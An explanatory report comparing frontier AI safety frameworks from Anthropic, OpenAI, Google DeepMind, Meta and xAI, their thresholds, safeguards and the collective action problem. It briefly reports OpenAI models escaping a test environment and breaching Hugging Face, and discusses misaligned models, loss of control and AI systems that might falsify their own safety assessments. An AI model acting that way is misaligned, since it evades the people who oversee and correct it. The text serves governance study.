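# How other AI developers could be pushed to match the strongest frontier safety frameworks

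## What frontier safety frameworks are, and why rivals' frameworks matter

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, test for and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. *Scaling AI Safely*, an early review of such policies by the Federation of American Scientists, defined "catastrophic" narrowly, as "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people". Separate company rules cover disinformation, abusive images and other everyday harms.

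The companies that need such a policy are frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023 and called it a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. By March 2026 eleven companies besides Anthropic had adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The companies adopted their frameworks voluntarily, although lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on the idea.

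Frameworks differ in what they cover and how firmly they bind the company. A strict framework does little to protect the public if a rival with an equally capable model takes much weaker precautions, so the weakest framework among the leading developers matters too.

### What a framework contains

A framework starts with a list of risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective 8 July, lists four: help for people with modest training who want a chemical or biological weapon, help for expert teams designing new weapons of that kind, sabotage by AI systems that companies or governments rely on heavily, and research automated so fast that it could upset international security. OpenAI's first list included cyberattack and persuasion. Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list in February 2026 without giving a reason.

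For each risk, the developer then names a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The threshold and safeguards together form an if-then commitment. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer will have the safeguards in place or, in the stricter versions, will stop work.

Biological weapons are the clearest example. The "if" in Anthropic's policy is a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The "then" is a set of protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Separate machine-learning models called classifiers screen users' prompts and Claude's answers, though trusted users can apply for exemptions. Staff and paid outsiders look for jailbreaks, which are ways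 to get a model past its restrictions. Security controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because a thief who had them could run the model without any safeguards.

Testing determines whether an if-then commitment is triggered, but it seldom gives a clear answer. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) reports that more than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. A developer with the same written threshold that waited for proof of danger would have had no reason to act on the same evidence.

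The wording of thresholds also leaves room for interpretation. The Federation of American Scientists complained that reasonable people would disagree about what counts as a "substantial" increase in risk, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had declared its risk tolerance, the probability and severity of harm it was prepared to accept. More precise rules have proved hard to follow. Anthropic admits on its web page for the policy that in the first year it finished one round of tests three days late and, in other rounds, did not use some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It responded by loosening the rules. The first version specified particular tests in advance, but since October 2024 the company has instead argued case by case that a model is far enough from a threshold.

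Finally, a framework specifies who makes the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgement on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, learn of the decision afterwards. Their explicit approval is required only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the risk a developer adds beyond what other companies' models already pose. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year a third party checks whether the company followed its procedures, though not whether its judgements were right.

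### The idea's origin in 2023

Holden Karnofsky developed the idea in 2023 with METR, an organisation then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR helped Anthropic write its first policy and published a general description of such policies a few days after Anthropic's came out. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the later rewrite of its policy. His account is the most detailed one, but as a participant he has a position to defend.

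One of the three goals he gives was to create forcing functions, by which he means public targets that a company would work hard to meet because missing them would be embarrassing. He thinks this succeeded at least once. Guarding Claude against jailbreaks on biological weapons took work from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts that Anthropic would have reached the same level of protection without something very much like the RSP. He is less sure that the result was worth the effort.

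Another goal was to create a testbed for regulation. If several large developers already used a safeguard, or agreed that it was needed, governments would find it easier to require. By 2026 this had worked for requiring developers to have a policy, but not for requiring any ambitious safeguard or a pause. The remaining goal was to give companies and the public a shared view of whether AI systems were becoming dangerous, by tying tests to specific ways in which a model might cause harm. He sees some success on this last goal.

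According to Karnofsky, a voluntary pause in AI development was never a core goal. METR's 2023 description of the policies allowed a developer to continue in some scenarios if it judged its competitors' progress unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other means of preventing it. The developer would have to tell its staff, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Many readers thought a pause was more central than this. The Federation of American Scientists quoted Anthropic's promise to pause as a costly signal that the company was serious. Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

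### The collective action problem

Suppose two developers have equally capable models, but only one prevents its model from helping with a biological weapon. An attacker will use the other model. The careful company has paid for its classifiers and annoyed some legitimate customers with false alarms, but the public is not much safer. This is a collective action problem. Each company bears the whole burden of its own restraint and gets only a small part of the benefit, so all of them tend to do less than would be best for everyone.

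The Federation of American Scientists compares the situation to climate change, where the danger comes from all companies' combined emissions. The comparison slightly understates the danger, because every cut in emissions helps somewhat, whereas a single unguarded model may be enough for a determined attacker. Safeguards at the leading company do delay the danger while no one else has a model as capable, but not for long. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the gap between leading US companies at often only a few months, and between US and Chinese models at six to twelve months, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

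Anthropic goes further and argues that a lone pause could make matters worse. If one company stopped to build safeguards while others went on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the field moved, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the others. This assumes that having a careful company at the front of the field does more good than the harm it causes by speeding up the competition. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in that assumption. The assumption may still be true, but it is the main point on which the company's critics and defenders disagree.

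Amodei has long hoped for a race to the top, in which companies compete to have better safety practices and one company's example leads the rest to improve. He restated this hope in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but conceded that such a race was no longer enough and that developers also had to slow the growth of capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has been racing towards superintelligence in order to run the safety race, and that its example leads competitors to join both races.

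Karnofsky is more pessimistic about the competitors. He rejects the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, the textbook game in which both players would be better off if both held back. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity. If he is right about even one of them, good example and assurances of good faith will not persuade that company, and someone has to make weak safeguards bad for its business.

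### The rewrite of February 2026

This reasoning led Anthropic to rewrite its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause. In the first version, an escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments had been conditional in principle, though few people read them that way.

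Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, changed the main terms as follows.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Pause training and deployment | No general promise to pause |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | Commitment for later capability levels | Recommendation to the whole industry |
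| Model able to do an entry-level researcher's job | Written case that the risks are acceptable | No separate threshold |
| Publications | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals |

The table reflects a distinction between Anthropic's plans as a company and its recommendations for the industry. The plans are measures it expects to carry out regardless of what other developers do. The recommendations describe what all frontier developers would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, and Anthropic commits to arguing for them but doesn't promise to follow them alone. For example, at the threshold for novel biological weapons, the company plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, but it recommends that developers be able to show that even well-funded attackers would probably fail. A few commitments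 fall between the two categories because they are competitor-contingent, meaning that their force depends on what rival developers do.

Anthropic's official reason is the collective action problem. Karnofsky adds two from inside the company. The first is that the next set of safeguards was out of reach. Leaders at Anthropic saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years, and he knew of no way to secure model weights against state-backed thieves by then without a pause that might last for years. The second is that the old policy put pressure on honest assessment. Finding that a model had crossed one of those thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to stop or slow down, with enormous damage to the company, so everyone involved had a motive not to find it. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says he felt the pressure.

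The second argument is a good one, but removing the penalty for an honest finding also removes the consequence that gave the finding its weight. Williams and Freund point out that an actual pause would have been a credible alarm and might have moved governments to act, whereas a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies release will not. They also worry that other companies will cite the change to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. On balance, they still prefer candour to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. Others have been harsher, including the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who listed the loss of the unilateral commitment among his charges against the company. Amodei replied in October 2026 with a list of costly decisions as counterexamples, an exchange thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

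Anthropic made four smaller revisions between April and July 2026. In version 3.1, it stated explicitly that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. In version 3.4, it again revised the threshold for automated research, which it admits has been hard to define. UA.News reported in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* that by November the company was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of new models.

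On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models had been low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it now considered the threshold met, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress (filing quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). The old policy would have required a pause or slowdown after a comparable finding until much stronger security was in place, but the new one did not. Anthropic nevertheless announced on 30 November that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Mathur adds that it delayed the first stage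 of training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The delay shows that a company can hold back without having promised to. It is weaker evidence that competitors or the public can count on such restraint, because Anthropic itself decided when to delay and for how long, and remains free to decide differently next time.

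### Who can press a developer to do more

Other developers can put pressure on a company even though they cannot forbid it anything. They compete with it for scarce researchers and for customers, and can win both away by being safer if recruits and buyers ask about safety. They can also promise to restrain themselves only if the company does the same.

Financial leverage is stronger. Frontier developers need a lot of capital, and investors can refuse it or attach conditions. Insurers can decline to cover a developer's liabilities or charge more to do so, and large customers can switch to another developer. Outside evaluators and standards bodies can only withhold their approval, which matters only when an investor, customer or regulator requires it.

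Governments can withhold public contracts and, where the law allows, permission to operate. Legislation Amodei proposed in November 2026 would let regulators block a model's commercial release, and even its training or internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable. That power could stop a well-funded developer that doesn't care about its reputation, provided the developer trains or sells its models within the regulator's jurisdiction.

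## How to tell whether one framework is as strong as another

Anyone who asks a developer to match the strongest framework in the industry needs a way to check whether it has. Frameworks are hard to compare directly because a company may be strict about one thing and lax about another.

### Counting common elements

The simplest test is a checklist. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checks for nine elements in the twelve frameworks that AI companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and the timing or frequency of tests each appear in nine. Only eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit to drawing out a model's full ability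 during tests.

A count like this can show which elements are missing. Amazon and xAI, the company behind the Grok models, gave no conditions for halting development. But it can't show whether the elements present are any good. xAI and OpenAI get the same tick for having thresholds, even though xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", while OpenAI wrote that it would not deploy a model above its High threshold until it had sufficiently minimised the risk. METR itself warned that some of the policies differ substantially.

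The count also goes out of date quickly. METR credited Anthropic with conditions for halting both deployment and development, based on version 2.2 of its policy. Two months later, in February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the general promise to pause.

### Eight dimensions of strength

A fuller comparison has to cover which risks the framework includes, how high and precise its thresholds are, what safeguards it requires, whether it applies to training and internal use, who makes the decisions, what outsiders can check, how easily the company can revise it, and whether the company has followed it.

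Frameworks differ in the risks they cover. In December 2025, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had thresholds for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and now handles it through product rules and investigations of misuse, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic's four current thresholds do not include one for cyberattack, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have one.

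The amount of harm a framework covers also matters. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, has a much lower threshold and covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. OpenAI (2026) published that document on 28 May and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. Anyone comparing another framework with OpenAI's therefore has to specify which one they mean.

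A low threshold is stricter than a high one because the safeguards apply sooner. Automated AI research is one of the few areas where thresholds can be compared numerically. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one way to reach the threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. The companies measure progress somewhat differently, but a doubling should come well before a fivefold speed-up, so Anthropic's threshold is stricter. However, at its higher threshold OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic would respond with planned security projects, monitoring and published reports.

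Developers can define safeguards by naming the controls or by describing the result. OpenAI mostly describes the result, asking whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it states that its examples of controls are not a definitive checklist. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI sets no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Judging by the framework's text, the objection is fair, because two companies could both promise to minimise a risk sufficiently and end up with very different protections.

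Rules that apply only at release miss dangers that arise earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, before any public launch. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly covered internal use. It required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model at the High level for cyberattack, but reaching the High level for biology or self-improvement did not by itself trigger that requirement. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed in public.

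Whether a company can excuse itself from its framework depends partly on who makes the decisions, who checks them from outside and how the framework can be changed. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI promises outside testing only where it judges that a release warrants it and testers are available. Anthropic must get a full external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their criticisms, but they can't block a model. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, and the company must publish them by the day they take effect. METR counted an update process in every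 framework's favour, though a rule constrains a company less if the company can easily rewrite it.

### Biological weapons: five frameworks side by side

Biological weapons are the best basis for comparison because all five of the leading Western developers cover them. The table gives the rule for the lower of each company's thresholds, which usually concerns people with limited skill making known weapons. The rows for Anthropic and OpenAI are based on their own documents. The other rows combine the texts METR quoted in December 2025 with expert reviewers' comments in the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

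| Developer | Threshold | Required safeguard | Who decides | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage | ASL-3 protections or better | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No general duty to pause; the company must report the risk and explain why the benefits justify it |
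| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices to create a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Security controls during development, and protection against misuse before outside release | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | No release; at the higher, Critical threshold, development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Security matched to levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and limits on deployment | Unclear who could stop a release independently of executives | Conditions for halting in the 2025 text; a reviewer considers the earlier pause promise void |
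| Meta | Help that would "uniquely enable" people of low or moderate skill to make known medium-impact weapons | Mitigation of any critical risk | The board has no power over deployment | Development stops if Meta can't mitigate a critical risk; a reviewer reports later backsliding |
| xAI | Numerical test results for malicious use, including weapons of mass destruction | Security and deployment safeguards | No defined authority | Conditions for halting deployment, but reviewers found no procedure linking a breach to a decision |

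OpenAI's threshold is worded slightly more strictly than Anthropic's. It applies when a novice could create any known biological or chemical threat with the model's help, while Anthropic's applies only if the weapon could cause a catastrophe and the user could also deploy it. Google DeepMind's comes closest to measuring risk itself because it uses expected harm, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, but this is very hard to estimate for an attack that has never happened. xAI's numerical results are the easiest for an outsider to check.

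The order changes for safeguards, where Anthropic's commitments are more specific than OpenAI's requirement. Anthropic commits to the ASL-3 controls, which include a reward scheme for people who find weaknesses, and to classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it deployed. OpenAI's actual protections may be just as good.

OpenAI's framework is again stronger on the consequences of failure, especially for new kinds of weapon. If a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent, OpenAI commits to halting further development. Anthropic promises only to use its existing protections more widely and to advise policymakers. But OpenAI writes the missing safeguard standard for such models itself, and it can resume development once it has done so. It may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection.

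None of the five does well on decision-making. Anthropic at least names the two people responsible, but the reviewers could find no decision-maker, advisory body or oversight body for xAI.

There is therefore no single ranking. One framework is clearly at least as strong as another if it is no weaker on any dimension, and by that rule neither Anthropic's framework nor OpenAI's matches the other. xAI's framework is weaker on most dimensions but has more measurable thresholds than either. Adding up scores would hide how the parts of a framework depend on one another. For example, a precise threshold protects nobody if nothing happens when a model crosses it. It makes more sense to set a minimum for each dimension and check whether a framework meets all of them.

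### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts gave letter grades against fixed standards. Each expert graded only some domains and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domains to get an overall grade.

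| Developer | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | F |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C+ for Anthropic and a C for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The index has the same grades, except for one passage that gives OpenAI a C+ with the same score of 2.28. The C fits the grading scale better, because a C+ corresponds to 2.3 and the institute evidently rounds down; otherwise Anthropic's 2.66 would be a B-. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ in the winter 2025 edition.

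The "safety frameworks" column is much better for comparing frameworks than the overall grade, which also includes performance on safety benchmarks, privacy, military work and lobbying. The column's four indicators cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The institute took them from SaferAI, a nonprofit whose more detailed assessment has 65 criteria. The column also reflects some things outside the documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework, but each got a D- rather than an F, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

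The companies' ranking again depends on the domain. Anthropic comes first in five of the six, but OpenAI leads in risk assessment, where the institute credits it with a broader set of tests and work with a range of outside testers. The lead doesn't show in the letter grades, because the top three companies all have a C+.

The grades are informed opinions, but the institute relies mostly on what companies disclose and can't verify their claims, so it has trouble telling a secretive company from a careless one. It doesn't assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. With so few experts, the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind may not mean much. Some indicators also give companies credit for completing the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October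 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific consensus that it was safe. Endorsing the ban has little to do with the strength of a company's framework, though the ban may be sensible policy.

Averaging lets Anthropic's B+ for sharing information partly offset its D+ on existential safety, even though being open about a danger does not control it.

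### What companies write and what they do

Companies sometimes fail to follow strong written policies. The index's experts praised Anthropic's framework for its provisions on outside review, yet one of them found that the company's safety evaluations had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report came later, in November. Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy, but the experts marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars someone from criticising the company.

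Counting admitted breaches is a poor way to judge compliance, because it favors developers with vague policies. Besides the late tests and missing techniques in its policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the specified tests of autonomy with others, and that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk. It could find them because the first policy was so specific. A developer that had promised only to test its models "regularly" would have had no breaches to report and would have looked more reliable. Anthropic then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, which made the rule easier to keep.

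Whether OpenAI followed its own framework when developing its Astra model is harder to judge. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was already rewriting its Preparedness Framework because Astra was close to the Critical threshold for cyberattack. On 1 September the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold and required stronger safeguards. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Whether it did so depends on when Astra first reached the threshold, when the new standard was ready, and what training took place in between. An auditor with access to the training records could settle the question, but an outsider can't settle it from the date of the announcement.

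A developer's practice can also be better than its written framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had paused some internal training, held back a model and begun to require safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company's 2025 framework did not call for all of this.

Someone comparing companies should grade the text of each framework separately from what the company does in practice. Practice is the better guide to how much danger a company poses today. The text matters more for putting pressure on a company, because staff, journalists and regulators can hold the company to it. A change to a published rule usually leaves a record, but outsiders may never find out that a company has dropped an unwritten precaution.

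### When the target moves

Another problem with a demand to be "at least as strong as the leader" is that the leader can change its policy. Suppose a rival had promised in January 2026 to be as strict as Anthropic. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed deployment past a threshold only with the required safeguards in place, so the rival would have needed a similar rule. After Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February, the rival could have dropped that rule, or never adopted it, and still kept its promise.

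This is a real possibility because the companies most likely to serve as the standard have all been loosening their policies. The experts on the index's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause, and called this a "moving goalpost". One argued that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry. It may have damaged trust, but Anthropic's February rewrite can't explain every change, because OpenAI had adopted its clause on less careful competitors ten months earlier.

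The same problem can arise in how a threshold is defined. Any measure of how much a model helps an attacker needs a baseline. If the baseline is whatever tools are available today, each dangerous model that a rival releases makes the next one seem less harmful. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its own with a world without generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic uses the best models of 2023. Meta's phrase "uniquely enable" is riskier. If it means that no other available tool would be enough, a competitor's careless release could raise Meta's threshold even if the wording stayed the same.

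A fixed minimum standard stays the same even if the leading developer weakens its framework. The standard can refer to a dated document, such as version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so that later revisions don't affect it, or it can list specific controls. Both approaches are easy to check, but both can become obsolete as models and attackers improve. Anthropic stopped listing controls for future models because it found such lists too rigid.

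A floor can instead specify the result a developer must achieve. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using a developer's products or by stealing its model weights. This standard stays the same when a competitor weakens its safeguards, and it can require better controls as attackers improve. However, it is difficult to decide what counts as a strong argument. Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about this, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide.

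A relative target still has the advantage of rising when the leader finds a better safeguard. An investor, customer or regulator can keep that advantage by requiring a developer to meet the fixed floor or the leader's current standard, whichever is stricter. The requirement then can't fall below the floor if the leader weakens its standard.

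## How far the best frameworks fall short of an adequate one

A rule requiring developers to match the leader can't protect the public any better than the leader's own framework does, and that framework might leave out precautions that nuclear operators and airlines regard as basic. SaferAI has measured this gap by scoring frameworks against the practice of older industries. Anthropic has described it by publishing its own plans next to what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

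### Sixty-five criteria from older industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after a 2024 summit on AI safety in Seoul. It used 65 criteria adapted to AI from risk management in nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total score. Risk identification means finding out what could go wrong and how it would happen. Risk analysis and evaluation means deciding how much risk is acceptable and choosing measurements that show when the company is near that limit. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company discloses.

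Within each group, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. Scores ran from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and 50% meant a structured approach with important gaps. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, two more checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

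| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of the twelve | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic's 34% was the highest overall score. The lowest was 8%, for Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses. The last column combines the highest score that any company earned on each criterion, using the same weights. If every company matched Anthropic, the typical score would nearly double, from 18% to 34%. If every company adopted the best version of each practice that any of them had already written down, it would reach 54%. The other 46 points represent commitments that no AI company had made in full.

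These percentages don't measure safety, and the researchers deliberately set a demanding standard. They scored whether a commitment was present, so a company could earn credit for a capability threshold far too high to be useful. They also took promises at face value. xAI got credit for several commitments to disclosure, although it had released Grok 4 without the usual document describing the model and its test results.

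SaferAI also had a conflict of interest, because it had helped G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, write the framework that came third with 24%. The team disclosed this, and anyone can check its published reasons for the scores. The ranking also depends on the decision to grade only the text. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind, but the AI Safety Index, which counts much besides the text, puts Google DeepMind well ahead.

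Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, and the February 2026 rewrite would probably lower some parts of the score and raise others. Anthropic had earned 50% for its general promise to pause training, which it has since dropped. All twelve companies scored zero on whether they promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, but Anthropic's current policy goes a good way towards such a promise.

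### What almost every framework lacks

In a mature industry, the parts of risk management depend on one another. The company states its risk tolerance and models how harm could occur. It uses both to work out which test result would mean the risk was about to exceed the tolerance, and how well the safeguards would have to work to bring the risk back down. For biological weapons, the warning sign might be a model's score on questions about laboratory procedure, and the safeguard target might be that fewer than 1% of attempted jailbreaks succeed.

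Stelling and colleagues found that no company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets of this kind for its misuse safeguards. None showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep the risk below a stated limit. Good work on one part of the problem often did not lead to good work on the others. For example, xAI published the most detailed account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, in five concrete steps, but scored lowest on risk treatment, at 5%.

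Safeguards against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it, were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%. Companies mostly described research they intended to do. Anthropic promised to develop an affirmative case that its models were safe but did not say how, and OpenAI listed properties it would want a safe system to have. The lack of detail may accurately reflect the science, since nobody yet knows which safeguards would work on a much more capable model.

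The gaps in governance are harder to excuse, because banks and nuclear operators have had senior risk officers, internal audit and risk committees for decades. Only Anthropic described a senior officer for AI risk in any detail. Seven of the twelve companies did not mention internal audit, and only G42 had a formal management committee for risk.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap may exist because companies haven't adopted known practices, while the gap in risk analysis may exist because the methods haven't been invented. The table supports this reading, since a company that copied its peers could reach 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. An investor or customer can therefore demand an audit committee now, but demanding a method that no one has invented is likely to produce only paperwork.

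One reason to be cautious about the 75% is that on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading Western developers. The leaders may be able to learn from these companies, but the companies may also find ambitious promises easy to write because their models are too weak to test those promises.

### Anthropic's plan beside its own recommendations

A table in Anthropic's policy compares the company's plans with its recommendations for the whole industry at each capability threshold. The two differ little at the lower thresholds. Anthropic expects to continuously meet its own recommendation on known biological and chemical weapons, and says much the same about sabotage by misaligned models, but guarantees neither. The plans and recommendations differ more at the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research, where the dangers are greater.

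The row on automated research now matters in practice because Anthropic declared this threshold met in November 2026. It based that finding on models still to come. Zinner points out that only a day before the declaration, the company had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold by itself. The row's main entries follow.

| Danger | Recommendation for the industry | Anthropic's plan |
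|---|---|---|
| Misuse or theft by outsiders, including states | A strong argument that even teams backed by leading states will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe; security roughly at RAND's level SL4 | Ambitious research projects on security; internal testers who find jailbreaks better than the participants in its reward scheme |
| Malicious insiders | A strong argument that even people with the most access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe; controls that reach up to the chief executive | Logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for suspicious behaviour by people or models |
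| Models with dangerous goals | A strong argument that training has not produced such goals, or that the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Systematic assessments of Claude's behaviour, including deliberate attempts to defeat the assessment methods |

SL4 is the second-highest of five security levels that RAND proposed in 2024 for protecting model weights, each meant to stop a different type of attacker. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. SL4 should stop the routine operations of the world's most capable hacking organisations, which mostly belong to states. SL5 should stop the same organisations even when they make the theft a top priority.

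The exact level of security Anthropic recommends depends on who is likely to attack. An international agreement could make adequate security cheaper, because developers and states that joined a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats.

The plan mostly describes activities rather than the results the recommendations call for, so Anthropic could complete all its security research projects and still have weights that a foreign intelligence service could steal. The red-teaming goal is an example of this problem. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished the goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It had built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the bounty programs run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. This is useful progress, but beating a few hundred bounty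 hunters doesn't show that a well-funded state team would fail. The goal also covered only chemical and biological weapons.

Logging has a similar limit. Logs can reveal that an employee has misused a model, and may deter others, but they don't prevent the first misuse. They are an especially weak control on a chief executive unless someone else has the right to see them and the authority to act on them.

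The plan comes closest to meeting the recommendation on dangerous goals. Even there, Anthropic recommends a very high standard of evidence, because by that stage AI systems might be doing much of the analysis and might be able to falsify it. This problem already arises in practice, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, and Claude is one of the systems being assessed. Including the review does no harm as long as nobody relies on it.

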